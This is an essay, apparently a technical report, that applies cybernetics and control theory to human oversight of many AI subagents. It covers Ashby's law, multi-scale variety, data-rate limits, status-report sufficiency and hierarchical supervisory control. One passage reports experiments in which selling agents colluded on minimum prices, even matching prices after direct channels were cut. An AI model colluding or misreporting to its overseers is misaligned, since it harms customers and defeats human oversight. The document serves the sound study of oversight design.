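An overseer can cause less disruption by stopping only the doubtful work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends software that traces which actions depend on one another, so that it can hold a doubtful action for a person's approval while unrelated work continues. If 40 of 1,000 contracts share a suspect clause, the other 960 can go out. But stopping selectively again requires variety. Choosing which of the 1,000 contracts to hold can take up to 1,000 bits, compared with one bit for choosing whether to stop everything, and the lawyer or the software has to identify the contracts that share the clause.

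### Attenuation and amplification

The management theorist Stafford Beer wrote about how managers cope with organisations that have far more variety than they do. They can use attenuation, which reduces the variety that reaches them, or amplification, which increases the variety of their responses.

In the contract office, the lawyer could make the agents draft from 20 approved templates, take away their permission to email clients, or ask for a one-line summary of each contract. All three are forms of attenuation, but they aren't equally safe. Templates and restricted permissions prevent some mistakes, while a summary only hides them. A contract that exposes the client to unlimited damages is just as dangerous if its summary omits that clause. An overseer could also avoid having too much to read by reading nothing, but Beer warned that "the lethal variety attenuator is sheer ignorance",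 a line quoted in Businessballs' *The Viable System Model*, a guide to his work.

Amplifying an overseer's variety is easy to confuse with extending its reach. If the lawyer tells every agent to write in 60 days' notice, one message changes a thousand contracts, but it is still one response, and it's wrong for every client who needs 30 days. If the lawyer tells them to use whatever notice period local law requires, contracts in 40 countries may change in 40 ways. The extra variety comes from the agents and depends on their knowledge of each country's law.

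Ashby measured this kind of shared work with a pack of cards. Picking out one card takes 5.7 bits. If one person names the suit, which takes 2 bits, somebody else has to supply the other 3.7. Similarly, a lawyer who sets a policy makes only part of each decision and has to trust the agents with the rest.

### Human variety times gain

Telukunta and colleagues put Beer's idea into an inequality:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

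Here V is variety and G is the "gain" from automated triage, summaries, tiered escalation, sending people only the exceptions, and AI help with supervision. Under the proposal, the inequality must hold at the busiest moment, and companies would treat any shortfall as a bar to deployment.

They don't give V a unit where they state the inequality, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose a person can choose among 1,024 responses, or 10 bits, and the agents have 2¹⁰⁰ states that call for different responses, or 100 bits. If V is a number of states, G has to be 2⁹⁰, which is about 10²⁷. If V is a number of bits, G has to be 10. (Ten times the bits means the tenth power of the number of responses, so this is a far bigger improvement than it sounds.)

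A company could more easily measure V as a rate. If the agents make 600 decisions an hour and a person can judge 12, then G has to be 50. But a filter that discards 98% of the decisions at random also has a gain of 50. The inequality has no term for how many bad decisions the filter discards, so a company could satisfy it by reviewing a smaller share of the decisions. Most of the listed gains are forms of attenuation, which reduce what the person sees, even though G multiplies the person's side of the inequality.

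Telukunta and colleagues also give a version in terms of entropy, where O is the oversight and A is the agents' behaviour:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, which cannot exceed H(O). Every overseer therefore meets the requirement, even one that never acts, for which both sides are zero. The requirement would have to limit the uncertainty in the outcomes, written H(E) in Ashby's own version, for an overseer to be able to fail it.

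The paper's evidence doesn't test either inequality, because it doesn't include measurements of V or G. Telukunta and colleagues classified 62 failures of AI agents and judged that weak oversight played some part in 69% of them, which is a good reason to worry about oversight.

Their most useful addition to Ashby is to insist that capacity be measured against peak load, because his game has no queues. A person who can judge 12 cases an hour can keep up with an average of eight. But if a shared tax database fails and 200 subagents ask for help at once, the last of them waits nearly 17 hours.

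### What an overseer can do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do, and holds that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. For example, a heater may be strong enough for a blizzard but have a setting that keeps it from ever running at full power. Timing also matters, because a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable, however good the heater is.

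One advantage of effective variety is that a company can estimate it from a log of decisions. A reviewer who can approve, reject, edit or escalate has up to 2 bits of variety per case. If they approve 98 cases in 100 and reject the others, they use 0.14 bits. The log can't show whether they approve so many because the agents do good work or because of approval fatigue, so somebody would have to plant a few known mistakes to find out.

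Chin and colleagues draw this distinction for the system that does the controlling. Applying it to subagents too seems reasonable for judging the quality of ordinary work, since what a group will do is far less varied than what it could do. For safety it is risky, because a subagent with permission to delete the customer database can delete it even if no subagent ever has. Removing the permission is more reliable than relying on subagents' past behavior.

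Janssen uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-time audit can't be the only form of oversight, because a fleet of agents goes on producing new behaviour. He rightly calls this an application of the law and not a proof, since the water bath shows that acting once can be enough if it leaves a working regulator in place. For example, an auditor who discovers that agents can email clients directly, and has the company remove that permission, prevents that mistake from then on. But Ashby's machine works only because the same few disturbances return. Agents that choose their own methods will sometimes do things that no auditor thought of, and an audit that ends in a certificate leaves nothing in place to deal with them.

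### Theorem or analogy

Berrisford calls applying Ashby's law to institutions and nations "more art than science". Variety depends on which variables the controller cares about, so a large company has no single figure for it. Several controllers may also act on the same thing with different aims, as parents and teachers do with a child, whereas Ashby's game has only one regulator.

Some social uses of the law do claim too much. One online commentary on Ashby's book claims that a narrow group of decision-makers arithmetically cannot regulate a varied organisation, and it assigns a regulatory variety of one to an organisation whose only approved channel is its leader. But regulatory variety counts possible responses, not channels, and a leader with a single telephone can give many different orders. There may be good reasons to want a more varied group, but the arithmetic supports one only if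 somebody has listed the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes and checked how often each outcome repeats.

Applying Ashby's law requires a table of disturbances, responses and outcomes, which people can sometimes fill in for AI agents. In a coding workflow, the overseer has a short, documented list of commands, each subagent leaves a full record, and an engineer can rerun the same job with a different response. Someone could fill in a small table of what happens when a subagent misreads the tax rules and the engineer stops it, restarts it or lets it carry on. They would still need to decide which outcomes count as different, and only a lawyer could do that for contracts. Nobody could list every disturbance for all the agents in a large bank. The bank can still use Ashby's law to look for disturbances its overseers have no answer to, but not to work out how many overseers to hire.

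## How the demand for oversight grows with the number of subagents

If subagents fail independently, going from 100 to 200 doubles what an overseer has to keep track of. If they all fail for the same reason, the burden may not grow at all. If they depend on one another's work, it can grow much faster than the number of subagents.

### Failing separately and failing together

Suppose a supermarket chain has 100 shops, and an AI agent in each one orders the next day's bread. Each agent gets its order badly wrong on 1% of nights, and someone at head office has to find those orders.

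If the agents fail independently, specifying which have failed takes 8.1 bits a night on average. A single agent's entropy is 0.01 × log₂ 100 + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.081 bits, and the entropies of independent agents add. About 1.9 of the 8.1 bits specify how many agents have failed, and the other 6.2 identify those agents once the number is known.

Now suppose all 100 agents use the same sales forecast, so they are either all right or all wrong. Anyone who knows whether one agent is right knows whether they all are, so the entropy of the group is 0.08 bits, the same as for one agent. Real groups probably fall between these extremes. In the middle row below, a shared fault hits every agent on one night in 200, and the agents' separate faults make up the rest of the 1%.

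| How the agents fail | Bits per night to specify which | Average bad orders per night | Nights with ten or more bad orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 8.1 | 1 | 1 in 13 million |
| Half of failures shared | 4.6 | 1 | 1 in 200 |
| All together | 0.08 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The shared failure can do more damage, even though the average number of bad orders is the same. A customer who finds no bread in one shop can usually get some in the next, but not when every shop has run out. Shared failures are also harder to catch. Comparing agents with one another is a common way to find errors, and it would expose one absurd order among 99 sensible ones. It fails when all 100 orders are too low by the same proportion, because they look consistent. An AI overseer that runs on the same model may also make the same mistake.

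The shared failure takes few bits to describe because "all of them" is a short message, but acting on it may be harder. Unless a corrected forecast fixes every order at once, someone has to redo 100 orders by hand before the lorries leave, so the chain needs enough staff for an emergency that comes three or four times a year.

With 1,000 shops, specifying the independent failures would take 81 bits a night. Specifying the shared failure would still take 0.08 bits, but that failure would leave 1,000 shops without bread instead of 100.

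Agents that run on the same model tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, each agent had to make something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic lighting) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Neither experiment measured how often agents fail together, and Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different contexts and don't all run on Claude.

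### Matching the coarse and missing the fine

Ashby's law compares totals, so it doesn't distinguish many small problems from one big one. Two people who can't cooperate may be able to move any number of chairs, but they can't move a couch. *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2025) uses this example to argue for a stricter requirement, the multi-scale law of requisite variety, under which an effective system must have at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. Complexity here means entropy, counting only differences that call for different responses, and scale is roughly the number of parts that act together. *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (Bar-Yam, 2004) had already proposed a similar law, but the later paper gives a definition of complexity for which the law provably holds.

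At scale 1, the complexity is the entropy of the whole group. For higher scales, one cut divides the group into two parts, another divides one of those parts, and so on. The complexity at scale n is the mutual information between the two parts separated by the cut that brings the total number of parts to n.

When the bread agents fail independently, one agent's state gives no information about the others, so the group has 8.1 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. When they fail together, any one agent's state reveals the state of the rest, so the group has 0.08 bits at each scale from 1 to 100, which also adds up to 8.1. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam proved that the total over all scales always equals the sum of the parts' separate entropies, however closely the parts are connected.

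Suppose head office can send only one instruction, "repeat last week's order", and must send it to every shop or none. This choice gives head office up to 1 bit at each of the 100 scales, or 100 bits in total, which is ample for a shared failure. But independent failures need 8.1 bits at scale 1, where head office has at most 1, so it can't correct shop 37 without disturbing the other 99.

The chain could instead put a manager in each shop who sees only that shop's order. These managers could correct any number of separate mistakes. But if the depot had only two-thirds of the usual bread, every shop would need to cut its order by a third, and no manager would know that. Because the managers would respond independently, their responses would have no complexity at the scale of the whole chain.

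Giving people more freedom therefore reduces the group's complexity at large scales. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a seven-person group in which a leader has two deputies, each deputy has two subordinates, and each person's behaviour has an entropy of 3 bits. If everyone copies the leader, the group has 3 bits of complexity at every scale up to 7. If the lower ranks decide some things for themselves, the group gains complexity at small scales and loses it at large ones, while the total summed across scales stays at 21 bits.

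Like Ashby's law, the multi-scale law can show that an overseer will fail but not that it will succeed. The figures between the extremes depend on the order of the cuts, but the law holds for any order as long as the same cuts apply to the overseer's responses and to the problems they answer.

Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, apply the idea to armies and argue that hierarchies suit large, uniform problems, because reports travelling upwards lose the details that local decisions need. Buffering can absorb small local problems, though, so not all of them need a decision. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a large structure absorbing raindrops. Similarly, if customers can easily walk to the next shop, head office may do well enough by watching only for town-wide shortages.

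### Errors that double

So far, each night's mistakes have been separate from the last night's, but some errors carry over and grow. Suppose the chain now has 1,000 shops. In 990 of them, the agent counts the unsold loaves and orders fewer next time, so an error shrinks by itself. In the other ten, the agent mistakes its own orders for demand, and any error doubles every night.

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep such errors in check. Tatikonda and Mitter, and separately Nair and Evans, proved general versions of it in the early 2000s. It applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes, so an error of 20 loaves grows by the same factor as an error of two. A controller can stabilise a linear system through a channel only if

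R > sum of log₂ λ, over all parts with λ greater than 1

R is the channel's rate in bits per step, and λ is the factor by which a part's error grows in one step if nobody corrects it.

Suppose head office knows the error in one of the ten shops to within a range of 16 loaves. By the next night the range has doubled to 32. One bit is enough to tell head office whether the error lies in the upper or lower half, which cuts the range back to 16, and head office can then correct for the middle of that range. But at one bit a night the range never shrinks, and any new disturbance widens it, so each of these shops needs more than one bit a night. The ten together need more than 10 bits a night, and the 990 shops that correct themselves need none.

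Adding another 1,000 self-correcting shops wouldn't change the minimum, but adding one more shop whose errors double each night would raise it by one bit per night. Head office also has to know which shops have errors that double. If every set of ten shops among the 1,000 is equally likely, identifying the right set takes a one-time total of 78 bits.

Checking less often doesn't reduce the information needed. A shop that reports once a week has to send more than 7 bits in each report, and the range of 16 loaves grows to 2,048 between reports.

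Unreliable reports raise the requirement. Sahai and Mitter's *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that a noisy channel's ordinary capacity doesn't by itself determine whether a controller can stabilise a system through it. If head office misreads a message, the error keeps doubling until a later message corrects it. The channel must therefore correct old mistakes faster than the errors grow, and the paper defines a stricter measure, "anytime capacity", for this.

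AI agents resemble linear systems only loosely. In the payment job with 50 subagents, one subagent might write a function that rounds prices wrongly, and others might copy it, so that the mistake spreads from one file to two, then four. This looks like doubling at first, but it stops when a test fails and a subagent notices, or when there are no more files to affect. Other errors, such as deleting a database, do their damage all at once. Nor can anyone halve the uncertainty about a misread tax rule by asking whether the error is in the upper or lower half of a range.

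Even for physical systems, the theorem changes when the system is nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to their causes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that keeping a nonlinear system near one point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from anywhere are different problems, whereas for linear systems the same theorem covers all three. For AI agents, the theorem is more useful for deciding where to look than for calculating a rate. An engineer could plant a small mistake in a test run, count the files it has reached an hour later, and spend more time checking the parts of the job where it spreads.

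### Counting relations

In the payment job, the refund code and the receipts have to round prices the same way. Each may be correct by itself but inconsistent with the other, so the engineer has to oversee the connections between subagents as well as the subagents themselves.

V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried in 1933 to count such connections for human managers. Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted the paper in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Graicunas counted six relations, because Tom deals with each man alone and with each in the other's presence, and each man has a view of the other. For n subordinates, the count has three parts:

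- The supervisor has n relations with individual subordinates.
- The subordinates have n(n − 1) relations with one another, because Dick's view of Harry differs from Harry's view of Dick.
- The supervisor has n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) relations with subordinates in groups. Each of a subordinate's n − 1 colleagues can be present or absent, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, and one of these has to go because it leaves the subordinate alone with the supervisor.

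Together they come to

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

This gives 44 relations for four subordinates, 100 for five, 5,210 for ten, and about 28 quadrillion for our 50 subagents. Graicunas also counted each pair and each group only once, which reduces the figure for ten to 1,068, but the total still roughly doubles with each new subordinate.

Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four. The formula doesn't establish this. He assumed that one person can watch at most 12 relations between subordinates and 28 with groups, and those are exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. (How many people managers can in fact supervise is a matter for measurement.)

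The usual objection to the formula is that it counts all possible relations, even ones that are never used. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, points out that Graicunas doesn't consider how often relations matter or how serious they are. Graicunas partly anticipated this, writing that the count matters much less when subordinates' work doesn't come into contact. His example was a British general in the First World War with six direct subordinates, three of whom led brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Nickols (2011), in *The Span of Control and the Formulas of V.A. Graicunas*, likewise writes that six heads of independent company divisions are easier to manage than six heads of closely linked ones.

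The number of relations an overseer must check among AI subagents depends largely on how the work is divided. If each of 50 subagents shares code with three others, there are 75 pairs to check, and doubling the number of subagents doubles the number of pairs. If every subagent can change every file, there are 1,225 pairs, and doubling the number of subagents roughly quadruples that. Groups of three or more need checking only where a problem can't occur without all of their members.

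Anthropic's experiments included both kinds of work. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, sharing a forum and reviewing one another's findings. They found 266 new flaws at a roughly steady rate. When one agent missed a flaw, it didn't hinder another's search, so the agents had little to coordinate.

Building the fantasy games was different because the agents' changes had to fit together. With two of the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 proposals in 12 hours but got few of them into the game, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of theirs in, but mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high success rate and much shared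 code. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, so a hierarchy alone doesn't seem to remove the difficulty of fitting agents' changes together.

### Failures that no single agent shows

An overseer could test every agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still have a group that fails. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the better one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing evidence that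 each member could have used correctly alone.

Telling agents to trust one another more wouldn't necessarily help. It would have helped in the hiring decision but done harm in another test, where an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

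Some group failures happen when agents follow their instructions exactly. In the dispute over programming languages, which Anthropic ran 120 times per model, each of the three instructions was harmless by itself. Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same cost, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Cutting off messages between agents therefore doesn't guarantee that they act independently.

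Anthropic designed these tests to bring out such failures, and every group ran on Claude models, so the rates aren't estimates for ordinary work. The tests do show that an overseer who reviews agents one at a time, however carefully, can miss a failure. If the sellers belonged to different companies, no company's overseer would have all the records. Reid and colleagues warn of such failures, which arise between organisations and outside any single organisation's controls. But a competition authority could spot the matching prices from the public listings without reading any agent's record.

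## When a compressed status report is enough

An overseer who reads status reports hopes to do without the full records, as the competition authority does when it uses public listings. Whether the reports are enough depends much more on what the overseer might do after reading them than on how long they are.

### Reports for a single decision

A report is sufficient for a decision if the overseer can choose as well with it as with the full record. This holds if, for each possible report, there is one response that is best in every state that produces that report.

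Take one coding subagent from the payment job. Its progress has 10 levels, its tests pass or fail, and it has either respected its permissions or breached them. That makes 40 states, or 5.3 bits. The engineer can let it continue, help it or stop it, and the best response depends on only two of the three facts:

| Permissions | Tests | Number of states | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached | Passing or failing | 20 | Stop |
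| Respected | Failing | 10 | Help |
| Respected | Passing | 10 | Continue |

A report with one value for each row carries at most 1.6 bits, and it is sufficient for choosing the right response. A report of the progress level has ten values and carries up to 3.3 bits, but it is not sufficient, because each value covers four states that together call for all three responses. If the 40 states are equally likely, an engineer who knows only the progress level can do no better than stop the subagent every time, which is right half the time and requires no report.

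A sufficient report for one decision never needs more values than the overseer has responses, since it could give the best response directly. It may need fewer. Ashby's butler has three possible guests and three drinks in the cellar, but he only has to know whether the guest is Mrs. B. When several responses are equally good, states can share a report value only if one response suits all of them, which is stricter than each pair having a response in common. If A or B suits one state, B or C suits another, and A or C suits a third, each pair shares a response but no single response suits all three.

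A status report that gives the best response also shifts the work of judging from the overseer to whoever writes the report. A person or monitoring program still has to examine the subagent closely enough to classify its state correctly.

Whether a report is enough depends on the decision it supports. Suppose the engineer can also restart a subagent, and restarting is better than helping when tests fail at progress level 3 or below. The "help" row then splits in two, so the report needs four values instead of three. If a customer asks when refunds will work again, the engineer needs the progress level itself to answer.

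### Reports for any decision

Statisticians use a stricter standard, called sufficiency. A summary of some data is a sufficient statistic for an unknown quantity if the rest of the data adds no information about that quantity. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 20 times to find out how bent it is. The full sequence of results can take 20 bits to record, while the number of heads has only 21 possible values and takes about 4.4 bits. Anyone who knows the number of heads learns nothing more about the bend from the order of the tosses, whatever they plan to do with the answer.

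A count of a subagent's mistakes is enough only if its chance of making a mistake stays the same from task to task. An engineer might count four mistakes in 20 tasks. If all four came in the last five tasks, the subagent may be getting worse, and the total wouldn't show it.

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision exactly when the second can be produced by garbling the first. Garbling means merging some of the signals or adding random errors, without observing the world again.

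The contract lawyer's two alarms both caught 90% of disasters, but one went off on 5% of ordinary days and the other on 40%. Anyone with the better alarm could imitate the worse one by ignoring a random 4% of its warnings and adding warnings on a random 37% of the days when it is silent. The better alarm is therefore at least as good for any lawyer, however bad a disaster or a lost day's work would be.

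A third alarm catches 99% of disasters and goes off on 20% of ordinary days. Neither this alarm nor the 5% alarm is a garbling of the other, so the choice between them depends on the costs. If a disaster costs £1 million, following the 5% alarm costs an average of £2,170 a day and following the third alarm costs £4,258. If a disaster costs £10 million, the 5% alarm costs £11,170 a day and the third costs £5,158.

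Blackwell's comparison can't rank the three-valued report against the progress report either, and counting their bits doesn't help. The comparison ranks the full record above both, but only because it doesn't count the effort of reading.

### Reports that predict later reports

Overseers usually make a series of decisions, so they also need to know what is likely to happen next. A common model for this is a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. Say a subagent moves among four states from hour to hour with these probabilities:

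| State now | Coding next | Testing next | Missing file next | Bug next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Testing | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Stuck on a missing file | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stuck on a bug | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

The engineer receives only the word "working" or "stuck". From either working state, the chance of being stuck an hour later is 10%. From either stuck state, the chance of working again is 50%. The reports therefore form a Markov chain of their own, and knowing the exact state wouldn't improve any forecast of later reports. Mathematicians call a chain lumpable for a given grouping of its states when all the states in a group have the same total chance of moving to each of the other groups.

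The latest report is no longer enough if one row changes so that a subagent never finds a missing file without help. The chance that a stuck subagent will free itself in the next hour is then 25% after one "stuck" report, 17% after two in a row, 10% after three and 6% after four, because most subagents with bugs have fixed them by then. The engineer can make up for this by also counting how many hours in a row the subagent has been stuck.

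If the overseer can intervene, the states grouped under one label must also react alike to each intervention. Suppose "stuck" covers both missing files and bugs, and help always resolves a missing file but only sometimes resolves a bug. The label may then predict well what happens to a subagent left alone, but predict poorly what help will achieve.

The number of hours stuck is an example of an information state, a summary that lets the overseer predict the cost of each possible action as well as they could from everything they have seen. The overseer must also be able to update the summary from the next observation without going back to the history. *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems* (2022) gives two standard examples. If the overseer sees the system's state perfectly, the current state is an information state. If not, the overseer can use the set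 of all states that fit what they have seen so far.

That set doesn't include probabilities, because the paper is about limiting the worst possible outcome. Suppose no bug takes more than three hours to fix. At the fourth "stuck" report in a row, the set shrinks to the missing file alone, and the engineer knows the subagent will wait forever. If a bug can take any amount of time to fix, both explanations stay in the set no matter how many hours pass, even though a bug has become very unlikely.

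A set of possible states can be large, and simpler summaries sometimes work equally well. The longer *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) gives alternative conditions that make it easier to verify that a summary qualifies. Both papers also define approximate summaries for overseers who lack the data or computing time to find an exact one.

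### Orders that the level below can carry out

An overseer who sees only reports also has to give orders in the terms those reports use. Control engineers have worked out exactly when such orders make sense. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) surveys the theory they started from.

They describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. A supervisor watches the events and can forbid some of them, such as the opening of a door, but not others, such as the breakdown of a machine. It can't make anything happen. Let L be the set of all possible histories, K the set of histories the supervisor wants to allow, and Σᵤ the set of events it can't forbid. (K isn't empty, and it includes every earlier stage of each history in it.) Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if and only if

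KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

An event that the supervisor can't forbid must never lead from an allowed history to one that isn't allowed. If K, the set of allowed histories, fails this test, it always has a unique largest subset that passes. The supervisor can enforce that subset instead, which is the least restrictive rule it can enforce within K.

Their best-known example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor can lock every door but one. It has to keep the animals apart while ensuring that both can always return to their starting rooms. The pair can occupy 25 combinations of rooms, but a supervisor with two internal states is enough. When either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other one in.

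Systems quickly become unmanageable as they grow. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a history of the field, points out that ten machines with five states each have nearly 10 million joint states. In 1990 Zhong and Wonham proposed splitting the supervisor into an operator, which controls the real system, and a manager, which sees only selected events and works from a simplified model built from them. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Real-Time Supervisory Control* (Ngo and Seow, 2018) calls the manager's controls "virtual" because only the operator can act on the real system.

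The arrangement has hierarchical consistency if the operator can achieve, in the real system, whatever the manager can achieve in the model. A report that merges two states can break this. Suppose the manager is an engineer, the operator is a lead agent, and a subagent that writes refund code reports "ready" whether or not it already has the key it needs from the lead agent to pay out refunds. The engineer orders that no refunds go out until an auditor has signed off. The lead agent can obey by withholding the key if the subagent doesn't have it yet, but can't stop the subagent from paying if it does.

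If the lead agent controls who gets keys, it can get around this by making sure that no subagent is ever "ready" while holding a key. The order then holds, but the subagents have less freedom than the engineer intended. Wonham and colleagues describe this as the usual disappointment for managers in such hierarchies. If the keys come from somewhere else, nobody can carry out the order.

One fix is to put more detail in the reports, so that "ready with key" and "ready without key" become separate events. This makes the manager's model bigger, and Wonham and colleagues warn that it can end up bigger than the operator's. *Hierarchically Consistent Controlled Discrete Event Systems* (da Cunha and Cury, 2002) describes another fix, which leaves the reports unchanged and limits what the manager may order after each one. This always produces consistency, but the manager may lose the ability to ask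 for things that the operator could do.

In Da Cunha and Cury's example, the manager wants the system to report A, then B, and then finish. The operator can achieve this by steering the system to a state that reports B and lets it stop. But another state also reports B, and there the operator can't prevent a further A. The manager can't tell the two states apart, so "finish after B" is no longer a possible order. Giving the second state its own label, B′, makes the order possible again. Da Cunha and Cury call a hierarchy strongly consistent if the manager can order everything that the operator can achieve, and they proved that this holds whenever no two reporting points in the system's history look the same to the manager.

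### Avoiding dead ends

An operator can respect every prohibition and still get stuck before the job is done. In 1996 Wong and Wonham introduced the observer property to rule this out. If the manager's model shows that a series of reports could come next, the property requires that the real system can produce that series from every state that fits the reports so far, perhaps with unreported steps along the way.

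Suppose that "refund paid" can follow "ready" in the engineer's model. A subagent without a key satisfies the property if it can still get one, since getting the key is an unreported step. If the bank has refused to issue the key, the subagent will never report "refund paid", but the engineer will keep waiting because the model still shows that report as possible.

*Polynomial-Time Verification of the Observer Property in Abstractions* (Pena, Cury and Lafortune, 2008) gives a small machine with the same defect. At the start, the manager's model allows the reports *a* and *b*. An unreported event can occur before either, and after it the next report can only be *a*. The paper's test for the observer property checks, for each pair of states that the system can reach with identical reports, whether one has lost a continuation that the other still has. A system with n states has at most n² such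 pairs, so a computer can run the test even on fairly large models.

The observer property also limits the size of the manager's model. Pena and colleagues explain that a model with the property never has more states than the original system, whereas one without it can have exponentially more. Leaving events out of the reports can therefore make the job harder to understand. Finding the smallest model with the property is computationally hard, but a fast method can add enough events to the reports to give the model the property.

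The observer property doesn't establish whether the manager's prohibitions will work, so control theorists add a condition called local control consistency. It requires that whenever an event the manager treats as unstoppable can come next in the real system, at least one route to that event is one the operator can't block. If both conditions hold and the operator sees every event, the manager can enforce a rule in the model exactly when the operator can enforce it in the real system.

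*Hierarchical Supervisory Control Systems* (Hubbard, 2000) reaches similar conditions by grouping states instead of selecting events. Every path through the real machine must appear as a path between groups, and every path between groups must correspond to one the machine can follow. Control inside each group must also be able to bring the machine to whichever exit the manager chooses.

The theory is much more complicated when the operator also misses some events. *Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2022) studies a condition called observation consistency. If two series of reported events look the same to the manager, they must have counterparts in the real system that look the same to the operator. This is demanding to check, and nobody has yet shown that a computer can always do it, even for systems with finitely many states. Komenda and Masopust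 recommend two stronger conditions that are easy to check. Either the reports include every observable event, or they include only observable events. The second condition is good advice for designing a status report. It rules out a line such as "understood the tax rules", because no monitor can see whether that happened.

*Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) establishes how hard it is to check two companion conditions. One of them applies when a manager treats a group of identical agents as interchangeable, and learns that some coder has finished but not which one. Both conditions can be checked quickly if an event in a given state always leads to the same next state. If it can lead to different states, as seems likely in any practical model of an AI agent, the check probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

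### Parts that hardly affect one another

Real organisations seldom meet exact conditions like these. In 1961 the economists Herbert Simon and Albert Ando showed that approximate summaries work well for nearly decomposable systems, whose parts have strong internal links and weak links to each other.

Suppose the payment job has two teams, one for payments and one for the website, each with coders and testers. Every hour, the coders pass 40% of their jobs to the testers in their own team, and the testers pass 40% of theirs back. Another 1% of each group's jobs goes to the same group in the other team. If all 100 jobs start with the payment coders, they spread out as follows:

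| Hours | Payment coders | Payment testers | Website coders | Website testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 59 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 49 | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 36 | 36 | 14 | 14 |

After three hours, the jobs in each team are split almost evenly between coders and testers. From then on, one total per team is enough to predict all four columns. For a single working day, the engineer could treat the teams as separate, since fewer than eight jobs change teams in eight hours. Over 40 hours, about 28 jobs change teams, and a forecast that ignored these moves would be badly wrong.

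A status report that is good enough for daily decisions can still be misleading for monthly ones. In Anthropic's experiments, the search for security flaws had parts that depended little on each other, but the games built in shared files did not.

### Accepting some errors

Rate-distortion theory, another of Shannon's inventions, is for people who can put up with some mistakes. They first decide how much loss results from each combination of true state and report. The theory then gives the fewest bits per report that keep the average loss within a limit D:

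R(D) = the smallest I(state; report) among all ways of reporting with an average loss of at most D

Suppose a fifth of the subagents have failing tests. Reporting "pass" or "fail" without error takes 0.72 bits per subagent on average. If the engineer can tolerate 5% of the reports being wrong, it takes only 0.44 bits.

Treating all errors alike can be dangerous when the important state is rare. Suppose 1% of subagents have breached their permissions. Perfect reports take 0.081 bits each. If the engineer accepts errors in 1% of reports, the minimum falls to zero bits, because a report that always reads "no breach" is right 99% of the time. The engineer would do better to allow no missed breaches but accept false alarms for 5% of the harmless subagents, which takes 0.042 bits per report, about half as much as perfect reporting.

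These minimums are averages over long batches of reports coded together. As with the dice, no one can send 0.44 bits about a single subagent, and waiting to fill a batch delays the reports.

### A checklist for short reports

An engineer deciding whether to rely on short reports could check five things:

- They know in advance which responses they might use. A response that someone thinks of later, such as restarting a subagent, may depend on a fact that the reports leave out.
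- States that need different responses produce different reports. One test is to take pairs of full records that produced identical reports and ask whether the engineer would treat both subagents the same way, both now and at the next decision.
- The parts of the job that have separate reports affect one another only slightly before the next reports arrive.
- Whoever or whatever writes the reports can tell the relevant states apart and has no aim that misreporting would serve.
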